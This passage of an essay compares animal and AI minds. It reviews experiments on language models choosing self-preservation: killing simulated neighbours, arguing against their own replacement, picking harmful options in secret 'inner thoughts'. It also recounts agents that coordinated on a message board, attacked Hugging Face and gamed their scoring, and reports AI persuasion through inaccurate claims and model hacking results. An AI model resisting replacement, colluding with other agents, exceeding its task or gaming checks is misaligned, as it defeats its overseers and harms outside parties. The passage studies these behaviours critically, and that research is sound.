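|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Only if people train or instruct the system to protect itself | Removing that training or instruction |
| Instrumental goal | When shutdown would prevent the system from reaching a goal, however the situation is described | A successor that would reach the goal instead |
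| Imitation | When the situation resembles one in which people or fictional machines fight to survive, even if no goal is at stake | A different description or role, even if the consequences stay the same |

The most informative experiments change either the description or the consequences and keep the other fixed. The system's abilities matter too. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons to preserve itself. If so, better reasoning should lead to more self-preservation.

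### Starving in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control agents that foraged on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving used two units of energy and staying still used one, while reaching a food source provided 50. An agent died if its energy ran out. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

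In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour would roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami ran the test twice and added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" the second time.

| Model | Killed the other agent | Killed it when told this was a game |
|---|---|---|
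| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0% |

One of the five, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Preliminary tests with "attack" in place of "attack and kill" gave similar results, so the verb doesn't seem to explain the killing.

GPT-4o attacked much less when the added sentence said it was only playing, which Masumori and Ikegami think suggests a genuine survival instinct. That would mean GPT-4o took a list of grid coordinates as a real threat to itself. Imitation is a simpler explanation, since the rules and the energy were the same in both versions and only the description changed. The rest of the prompt also encouraged the model to act like a living creature by listing the agent's age and descendants and asking for its "thoughts and feelings".

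The percentages are less precise than they look. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition. If so, GPT-4o killed in five of six trials without the added sentence and in one of six with it. A difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time by chance if the sentence had no effect.

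In a second experiment, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was safe in one version but crossed a poison zone in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent entering the zone would die soon.

| Model | Complied, safe route | Complied, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% |
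| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Several models thus avoided the poison and disobeyed their instructions, but they may not have been putting survival ahead of the task. Agents that obeyed got less than half as far north on the poisoned route as on the safe one, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. A model may have turned back because a dead agent can't fetch the treasure, which is the same argument Omohundro made about chess. A clearer test would use a task that the agent could complete by dying. Omohundro's argument implies that the agent should then go ahead, while a model imitating a frightened person might still hesitate.

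The more capable models don't consistently show more self-preservation. GPT-4o often killed its neighbour and often turned back instead of walking into the poison, whereas GPT-4.1 never did either.

### Voting on one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, studied replacement by a successor rather than death in a simulated world. They told a model that it was an AI system in use at a company and showed it test scores for itself and a possible replacement, whose average score was up to five percentage points higher. The model had to recommend either keeping the current system or switching. They then showed it the same scores but told it that it was the replacement.

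The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 such scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when the model is the old system, and recommends switching when it is the new one. A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also recommend the other system in both roles 25% of the time, which almost never happened. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%. Scores on a difficult science test didn't predict the rate.

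Models in the old system's role often invented costs of switching, but dismissed the same costs when given the new system's role. To find out which role distorted their judgement, Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to decide as outside judges. As judges, the models often kept the old system too when the improvement was small. But overall, the models with the highest rates departed from the judges' decisions mainly when defending the old system.

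This control makes it less likely that the models were only being cautious, but they may have been arguing for whichever side they were given, as a lawyer does, rather than trying to preserve themselves. It would help to compare these results with those from a model that plays a salesman for each system in turn, because a salesman has a side to defend but doesn't disappear if he loses the sale.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on one model, Qwen3-30B. Migliarini and colleagues tested two versions of it, including a "thinking" version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

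| Addition to the prompt | Standard version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The replacement is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Models resisted less if the successor was a version of themselves. Bostrom's account of goals that continue in another system would explain this, but so would imitation of people, who also tend to prefer an heir to a rival. The thinking version's drop from 33.2% to 16.7% is also not much larger than the ordinary variation between runs, since its rate without any addition had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

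The effect of reasoning is more useful for choosing between the arguments. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had a rate of 85.6% when it answered immediately and 41.6% when it reasoned first. If models protected themselves because they had worked out that survival serves their goals, more reasoning should have raised the rate. The fall suggests that models habitually speak for their assigned side and that reasoning partly corrects this. However, a model that reasons may also recognise a test and give the answer the testers want. This is a real concern because the thinking version had a lower rate when the prompt called the exercise an evaluation.

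A low rate of resisting replacement isn't always a sign of good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every alternative, including models with worse scores, as its replacement at least half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the better scores.

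Researchers have reported that some AI agents resist shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied in 2025 that ambiguous or conflicting instructions may explain much of this behaviour without any goal of survival.

### Asking for a secret thought

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario makes the model choose between an ethical action that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running. The researchers asked for two answers to each scenario, a "superficial thought" that the user would see and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden.

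| Model | Harmful choice, answer for the user | Harmful choice, "inner thought" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| Grok 4 | 2.7% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 25.3% | 1.3% |

The inner thought that Lu and colleagues use to reveal what guides a model's actions is only more text that the model wrote on request. Asking for both a public answer and a secret one suggests that the two should differ, and in fiction the secret one is usually sinister. Qwen3-30B's answers fit this explanation because they did differ. But it chose the harmful option in public and the ethical one in secret, so its "inner thought" can hardly be a hidden survival instinct.

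In the answers meant for users, which are closer to ordinary behaviour, the highest rate of harmful choices was 37.3%, for the standard version of Qwen3-30B. That is far too high for a model that can act on its choices, whatever the cause. Lu and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity related to self-preservation, and adjusting it changed how often a model made harmful choices. Developers might be able to use this as a safeguard even if they never learn where the pattern came from.

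### What immortality leaves open

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the 19 studies reliably showed how models behave in real use. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

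Imitation explains the experiments on current models better than an instrumental goal does. The rate of self-preserving choices changes greatly with how the situation is described or which role the model is assigned, and models often favour themselves even when shutdown would not interrupt a task. The experiments also count against the strong version of Zador and LeCun's argument, because systems that never evolved sometimes make self-preserving choices without being told to survive.

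These experiments are a weaker test of the instrumental argument. The argument applies best to an agent that pursues one goal for a long time and knows that nobody else will finish the job, but most of the experiments tested a single decision in an invented situation. As developers give agents longer tasks, they should check whether an agent still accepts shutdown when it has almost finished, and whether its response changes if another copy could take over.

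A system that cannot die lacks one source of self-preservation, the inherited instinct of an animal that has to keep its body alive. It might still protect itself in order to achieve its goals, or because it learned to from human writing, and being able to copy the system doesn't remove either possibility. A developer could also restore something like the missing instinct by building the vulnerable robot that Man and Damasio propose. Its owner would have to expect some resistance to being switched off, because the robot would be designed to protect itself.

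## What follows from a model's lack of a social life?

Many animals that people consider clever, such as apes, parrots and elephants, live in groups whose members know one another for years. A language model mostly deals with strangers, and its parameters don't change when a conversation ends. It might therefore lack the skills that group life produces or the restraints it imposes. So far there is more evidence that the restraints are missing.

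### Why group life might make a mind cleverer

*The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) begins with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors to scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. The kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered cheaper ones. Humphrey thought natural selection should work the same way, so that an ape wouldn't have more intelligence than it uses. But the wild gorillas he had watched led simple lives with plenty of food. He concluded that they needed their intelligence mainly to deal with one another. Unlike a fruit tree, a gorilla may change what it does when another gorilla approaches.

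This idea is now called the social intelligence hypothesis. The paper *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) gives a strong version of it, in which reasoning and problem solving are by-products of abilities that evolved for social life. Humphrey also thought that social habits of mind affect how people treat lifeless things, according to his own summary quoted in the blog post *Nicholas Humphrey* (2010). If so, people may be inclined to treat a chatbot as a companion whatever it is like inside.

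The best-known evidence is the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding in the 1990s that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. One possible reason is that an animal gains by predicting its companions and by being hard to predict itself, so each improvement in one animal makes the problem harder for the others.

A 2017 study by Alexandra DeCasien and colleagues challenges this hypothesis. They compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size, while group size and other measures of social life did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because fruit is harder to find and provides more energy. Dunbar measured the neocortex rather than the whole brain, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the newer one makes it hard to treat group life as the main cause of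 large brains. Very close cooperation may even lead to smaller brains. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) reports that among social mammals, brains get smaller as groups become more closely related and divide up their work.

Culture may explain more about people in particular. Many animals copy one another, but human knowledge builds up over generations, which researchers call cumulative culture. Joseph Henrich, whose work on seal hunting Patel cited against Sutton, gives the example of John Franklin's Arctic expedition, whose men died in the 1840s in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors had normal human brains but had not learned how to hunt seals there.

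A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues supports this view. They gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and tools, but far better on social tasks such as copying a solution. A child's advantage at that age seems to lie mostly in learning from others.

### What social ties do besides teach

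A person's ties to her community affect how she uses her social skills. Other people remember what she did and can punish her for it. She also depends on them for help and is attached to some of them for life.

A simple calculation shows why it matters that two animals will meet again. Suppose that cheating a partner brings a single gain *g*, that every later meeting with a willing partner is worth *b*, and that a cheated partner never cooperates again. If *w* is the chance that each meeting leads to another, the animal can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) more meetings, so cheating pays only if

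*g* > *b* × *w*/(1 − *w*)

An animal that cheats gives up nine future meetings when *w* is 0.9, one when *w* is 0.5, and none when *w* is zero. Reputation strengthens the effect, because an animal that cheats one partner may also lose other partners that saw or heard about it.

Animals don't have to do this calculation. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how the hormone oxytocin helps a mammal mother and her young bond during birth and nursing. Grooming or eye contact seems to trigger the same chemistry in friendships and alliances. Punishment is older than human law, since colonies of social insects police workers that try to reproduce. People have added institutions, such as courts and contracts, that work between strangers.

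A model that talks to a stranger and keeps no memory of the conversation is close to the case where *w* is zero, but its developer is not. OpenAI withdrew the update that made its model flatter users within days, because it expected to need its users' goodwill again. A model's behaviour can therefore affect its developer's reputation, but the consequences reach the model only if the company retrains or replaces it.

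### Do models need company to become human-like?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think that AI will eventually need something like a society. They argue as follows:

1. A model trained on a fixed collection of data can learn only what that collection contains or implies. A system trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result.
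2. A system that acts can generate new data. But if it is alone in a small, unchanging world, it settles into repeating whatever works and stops learning.
3. Other learners keep changing the world. When cheetahs get faster, gazelles face a new problem, and the faster gazelles then create a new problem for the cheetahs.
4. Each solution can therefore lead to the next, which the paper calls "compounding innovation". Human culture works this way, and it produced the text on which language models train.

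Game-playing programs provide some support. A beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. If it plays against copies of itself, its opponents improve as it does. AlphaStar needed more variety, so its developers trained it against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn different strategies.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that this falls far short of a society. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a small set of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. Copying spreads good ideas, but if inventing takes a lot of effort, copiers do better than inventors and the group invents less. They hope that combining several kinds of interaction will work better than any one of them has alone.

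In *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, Eppe and Oudeyer (2021) make the related complaint that AI research neglects the changing social world to which human intelligence adapted. *The SocialAI School* (2023) describes software for testing social skills, starting with those that babies develop at around nine months, such as following someone's attention and understanding pointing.

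Even without a social life, a model may get much of what it needs from reading. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* suggested in 2024 that models "may have implicitly absorbed trace elements of social intelligence" by learning to imitate people. Human text contains quarrels, apologies, negotiations and advice about all of them. Henrich's argument on balance supports this view. If a person's cleverness comes largely from earlier generations, a model can also learn the part that those generations wrote down.

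The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about inventing and the other about skills that people already have. The recent success of models at research-level mathematics shows that a system can solve very hard problems without growing up in a society. But people set those problems, and a society also has to come up with the next ones. If the reply based on text is right, a model should have good social skills without having had a social life, and this prediction is easier to check.

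### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on one such skill, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI model that argued for the statement, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

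The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
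| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence. The firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

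It is less clear that AI won through social skill. AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37, and across all the groups the number of these claims correlated closely with how much opinions changed. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

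So AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much information it can produce, which has little to do with understanding other minds. Even so, the slowed-down AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world. If persuasion required a social life, the AI should have lost, so the tie is evidence against that idea, though it doesn't show that models understand people the way a friend does.

The experiments also left out much of social life. The partners were strangers who wrote to each other for 15 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

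### The message board of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was an unplanned test of another social ability, working together. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. The two organisations published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

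OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. On 8 July one of these agents found that it could leave messages where others would see them and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their tasks.

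According to OpenAI's earlier account, relayed by The Decoder, the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their records and fail them for it, though OpenAI wasn't using any such check.

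The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' records. Only 21 gave helping other agents as a reason. But agents helped each other throughout the wider project. They shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. When another pressed it to keep its word, it gave in, writing that "continuity and fairness says go".

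The agents also developed customs. One created a personal mailbox, and hours later another saw such a mailbox and copied the idea. They appointed owners for shared work and used "hold" and "veto" to stop one another. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had written them. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice.

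This is a small example of what Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues predicted. The investigators think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time. But the agents didn't work out how to cooperate from scratch. "Owner", "hold" and "veto" are ordinary words in human organisations, so the agents were probably drawing on human text. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some settings. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model, which may have helped them understand one another.

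### Social skills without social restraints

Both cases suggest that social skill and coordination can appear without the ties that restrain social animals. The table compares those ties with what the AI systems had.

| | Person in a community | AI in the persuasion study | Agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Lasts for years | None with the participant | Names on the board, for a few days |
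| Dependence | Needs others for work, care and company | Did not need the participant | Needed one another's discoveries, but not Hugging Face's goodwill |
| Sanctions | Gossip, exclusion, law | None from the participant | Vetoes by other agents, and the scorer they expected |
| Lasting bonds | Family and friends | None after the conversation | None known to outlast the run |

The July agents did have some social ties, but only to each other, and these often made matters worse. One agent acknowledged that breaking into outside systems was beyond its task and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

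The agents expected to be scored, which was a kind of sanction, but this didn't stop them from cheating either. They responded by looking for ways to make their cheating seem legitimate.

A veto did prevent some harm. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data. Another agent, which had been the first to find a way into Hugging Face, objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked dropped the plan.

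None of this is unique to machines. Chimpanzees groom their allies but also kill members of neighbouring groups. Social ties mostly protect those inside the group, so giving agents stronger ties to one another would not necessarily make them safer for anyone else. The July agents lacked a tie to the people their actions affected.

Two cases can show that this combination is possible, but not how common it is or that the missing ties caused the harm. In the persuasion study, the human persuaders were also anonymous and would never have to face the person they had misled, so we can't learn from the study whether a reputation would have made anyone more honest. The July agents differed from ordinary ones in several ways. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were running with reduced safeguards, and their tasks themselves involved hacking.

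The investigation also had limits. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and the investigators were not allowed to examine how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the main model themselves. The text was far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable.

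Researchers could test whether ties make a difference by giving some agents a lasting identity and a record that outsiders can see, giving others the same task without either, and comparing how each group treats a third party. A third condition, in which only other agents can see the record, would also be useful because the July agents already had something like it.

Ties of this kind need not copy human ones. For example, an agent can have a public record of its actions without having friends. An editor's note in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that human-like social intelligence should perhaps not be the goal, partly because people would then be less likely to mistake a machine for a person.

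Until something like this exists, the restraints have to come from the people who build and use the system. A campaign that wants to mislead a million voters through conversation has so far needed thousands of people to do it, and some of them would refuse or talk to a journalist. With a persuasive model, it needs far fewer people, and whether the model refuses depends on how its developer trained it.

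## Which inferences from animals to AI systems hold up?

Inferences from animals' bodies, deaths and social lives to AI systems are arguments from analogy, and so is the inference that a model of a certain size must be as clever as some animal. Philosophers have long studied such arguments, and their work helps explain why some of these inferences succeed and others fail.

### How an argument from analogy works

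The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form:

1. One thing, the source, is similar to another, the target, in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. They orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that living creatures inhabit them. The similarities are real, but Reid had little reason to think that a moon or a daily rotation produces life.

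We can't judge an argument from analogy by counting similarities, because some similarities weaken it. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so this extra similarity weakens the case for life on Mars today.

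In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that an argument from analogy is acceptable only if the known similarities are causally connected to the inferred feature and the two things compared have no known essential difference. Physicists once treated heat as a kind of fluid, but by Hesse's standard that analogy failed once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia article, finds her rules too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction, but his argument was still a good reason to try the experiment.

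Bartha replaces Hesse's rules with two tests:

- **Prior association:** in the source, there is a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature.
- **Potential for generalization:** there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference would break it.

An argument that passes both tests may show only that its conclusion is worth investigating. For example, in 1934 a pharmacologist noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain, and experiments on animals and then people confirmed that it did.

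### What an aeroplane shares with a bird

Birds and aeroplanes show how one feature can carry over while another doesn't. A wing moving steadily through air produces an upward force:

lift = ½ × *ρ* × *v*² × *S* × *C*

Here *ρ* is the air's density, *v* the speed, *S* the wing's area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The formula doesn't include the wing's material, so it applies to aluminium wings as well as feathered ones. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, which is why a fast aeroplane can carry much more weight per square metre of wing than a bird.

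Flapping mainly pushes a bird forward. An aeroplane also needs thrust, but a propeller or jet engine can provide it. It would be a mistake to infer from birds that aeroplanes must flap, because flapping is only one way to produce thrust.

A bird's limits don't carry over to aircraft either. The heaviest living birds that can fly weigh about 20 kilograms, partly because a much heavier bird's muscles couldn't get it off the ground. Airliners can weigh hundreds of tonnes because engines don't have that limit.

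To decide whether a body or a social life is essential, like lift in flight, or replaceable, like flapping, we have to know what it does for an animal and whether something else could do the same for a machine. For example, a body lets an animal observe the results of its actions, and a coding agent can observe some results of its own actions by running a program.

### The brain as a proof of possibility

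A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. If human thought is the work of that brain, then no law of physics prevents a system of that size and power from thinking as well as a person. This inference doesn't require computers to resemble brains, because a single example is enough to show that something is possible, as birds did for heavier-than-air flight.

Someone who believes that thought needs an immaterial soul would reject the first step. Few AI researchers believe this. Even LeCun, who is sceptical of current systems, told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He objects only to calling human intelligence "general", because evolution specialised it for what our species needed. On his view, the brain proves that intelligence like ours, with its gaps, is possible.

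The proof doesn't show when anyone will build such a machine, or whether language models are the way to do it. Birds had been flying for more than 100 million years before the Wright brothers did, and nobody could have predicted when people would fly by watching them. The proof also rests on a whole person, with a body, an upbringing and a long evolutionary history, so it doesn't show that 20 watts would be enough to produce such a mind from scratch.

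The human brain does not set an upper limit for AI systems, because it evolved under constraints that data centres don't have. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and for most of history people had to find enough food to keep their brains running.

Bees can recognise human faces, which shows that fewer than a million neurons can be enough for this task, at least in a brain shaped by evolution. This gives engineers a reason to look for learning methods that need fewer examples, though it doesn't show how those methods work.

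### When the same task produces the same features

In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle. The image classifier AlexNet has edge detectors of much the same kind in its first layer. They developed as training adjusted the network's parameters, without its designers programming them in.

A plausible explanation for this similarity is that cats and image classifiers both have to interpret natural scenes, and edge detectors help them do it. Edges often mark where one object ends and another begins, so they describe a scene compactly. The inference from a shared task to a shared feature therefore passes both of Bartha's tests.

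The match in edge detection is not completely independent, because AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design whose general layout was based on the visual system. The match also covers only an early stage of vision. A classifier can detect edges as a cat does and still use them quite differently in later layers.

### Can a language model predict brain activity?

Researchers have looked for a similar match in language. They show sentences to people in a brain scanner and give the same sentences to a language model. They then fit a formula that predicts the activity of each small region of the brain from the numbers inside the model, and test the formula on sentences they held back. The resulting "brain score" is

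*R*² = 1 − (error of the prediction) / (error of always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means that the model was no better than guessing the average.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, predicted as much of the variation in one set as the noise in the data allowed. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, may be optimized to predict the next word. Even models with random parameters did well, which led to speculation that the design of these networks is itself brain-like.

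Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found much more mundane explanations. They focused on two experiments, with nine and six participants, who read short passages in a scanner that recorded their brain activity after each sentence.

Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random, so some sentences from a passage could be used to fit the formula and others to test it. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that recorded only which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were, with no information about language. These features outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments.

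The researchers then kept whole passages apart and tested the model with random parameters again. The length of each sentence and its position in the passage accounted for 98% of what this model could predict in one experiment and all of it in the other. The researchers had added up the model's numbers for all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences tend to have larger totals even if the model has learned nothing.

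The trained model did capture something more. Feghhi and colleagues added simpler features one at a time, and the table shows how much of the model's successful prediction those features could account for at each step.

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length and position of the sentence | 39% | 61% |
| Adding a fixed meaning for each word | 81% | 90% |
| Adding the sense of the word in context | 86% | 93% |
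| Adding the structure of the sentence | 90% | 98% |

Most of the match between the brain and the model comes from sentence length, position and the meanings of single words. The match in word meaning is a real similarity, since both respond to what a text is about. But much older programs also assign similar numbers to words with similar meanings, and nobody thinks those programs understand language as people do.

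GPT2-XL's results on the other two sets of recordings were no more impressive. In one set, recorded with electrodes, the position of each word in its sentence accounted for about 82% of the brain activity that GPT2-XL predicted. In the other, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

These results weaken one argument for a deep similarity but don't rule it out. GPT2-XL dates from 2019, and Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that complex features might matter more in studies with much more data from each person. Li (2024), in *On the Shape of Brainscores for Large Language Models (LLMs)*, notes that scores are low and vary between studies, and concludes that models still differ considerably from brains. That conclusion is too strong, because noise in the scanner would keep scores low even for a model that worked exactly like a brain.

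### Testing a mind without taking its word

Feghhi and colleagues used a method that animal researchers learned from the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin. In the early 1900s, Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans began to fail. He had been watching the questioners, who moved very slightly when he reached the right number.

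Pfungst removed the cue and checked whether the ability remained. Researchers can check brain scores in the same way by keeping whole passages in either the training data or the test data, without splitting any between them. Alek Safar's clock-reading test used new drawings, which removed another possible cue, familiarity with pictures from training.

Animal researchers also prefer the simplest sufficient explanation. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. The rule is useful for AI, but an explanation that is unlikely for an animal may be the simple one for a model. For example, one of the first possibilities to rule out for a language model is that it memorised thousands of exam answers, which would be far-fetched for a chimpanzee.

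Failures need to be interpreted just as carefully. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to machines the distinction between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular test. He had worked with Zhenglong Zhou on images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as objects. The classifier had to choose a label from a fixed list, and people often guessed correctly when Zhou and Firestone asked them which label it had chosen. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision had come from asking people and machines different questions.

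The comparison also has to use people's actual performance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against holding animals and machines to an idealised standard of human ability that people don't meet. Safar avoided this by also testing people on his clocks.

These methods transfer well because they guard against the experimenter's mistakes, which don't depend on what kind of mind is being tested. They are not always sufficient, though. Unlike Hans, a language model may have been trained on descriptions of the test it is taking. It may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

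### "Less smart than a cat", so nothing to worry about yet?

LeCun's house cat reply of May 2024 was part of a longer argument, reprinted in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, that learning to control superhuman AI is not urgent. He compared people who call it urgent to someone in 1925 demanding ways to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. At that time, he wrote, nobody had invented the turbojet or flown the Atlantic non-stop. (John Alcock and Arthur Brown had flown it in 1919, but his argument doesn't depend on this.) Jets later became very safe through decades of engineering, and he expects the same of AI.

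Engineers can't test the parts of an engine that nobody has designed, but people in 1925 still had good reason to make existing aircraft safer. The next year, the United States passed a law that led to pilot licences and aircraft inspections. Comparing AI to aircraft also assumes that early AI accidents will be small enough to learn from, as early aircraft accidents were. People who fear losing control of AI dispute that assumption.

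The comparison with a cat is a separate argument, and it seems to run like this:

1. Current AI systems lack a cat's understanding of the physical world, its memory and its ability to plan.
2. They are therefore less smart than a cat.
3. A cat can't escape human control or do harm on a large scale.
4. So current AI systems can't either, and it is too early to worry about controlling their successors.

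Even if we accept the first three steps, the fourth doesn't follow. The argument depends on cats being harmless because they aren't smart enough, which is the prior association in Bartha's first test. But even among cats, intelligence doesn't determine how dangerous an animal is. A tiger is dangerous mainly because of its size, and it doesn't have to be smarter than a house cat to kill a person.

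The argument fails Bartha's second test too, because AI systems have dangerous skills that no cat has. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how models performed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

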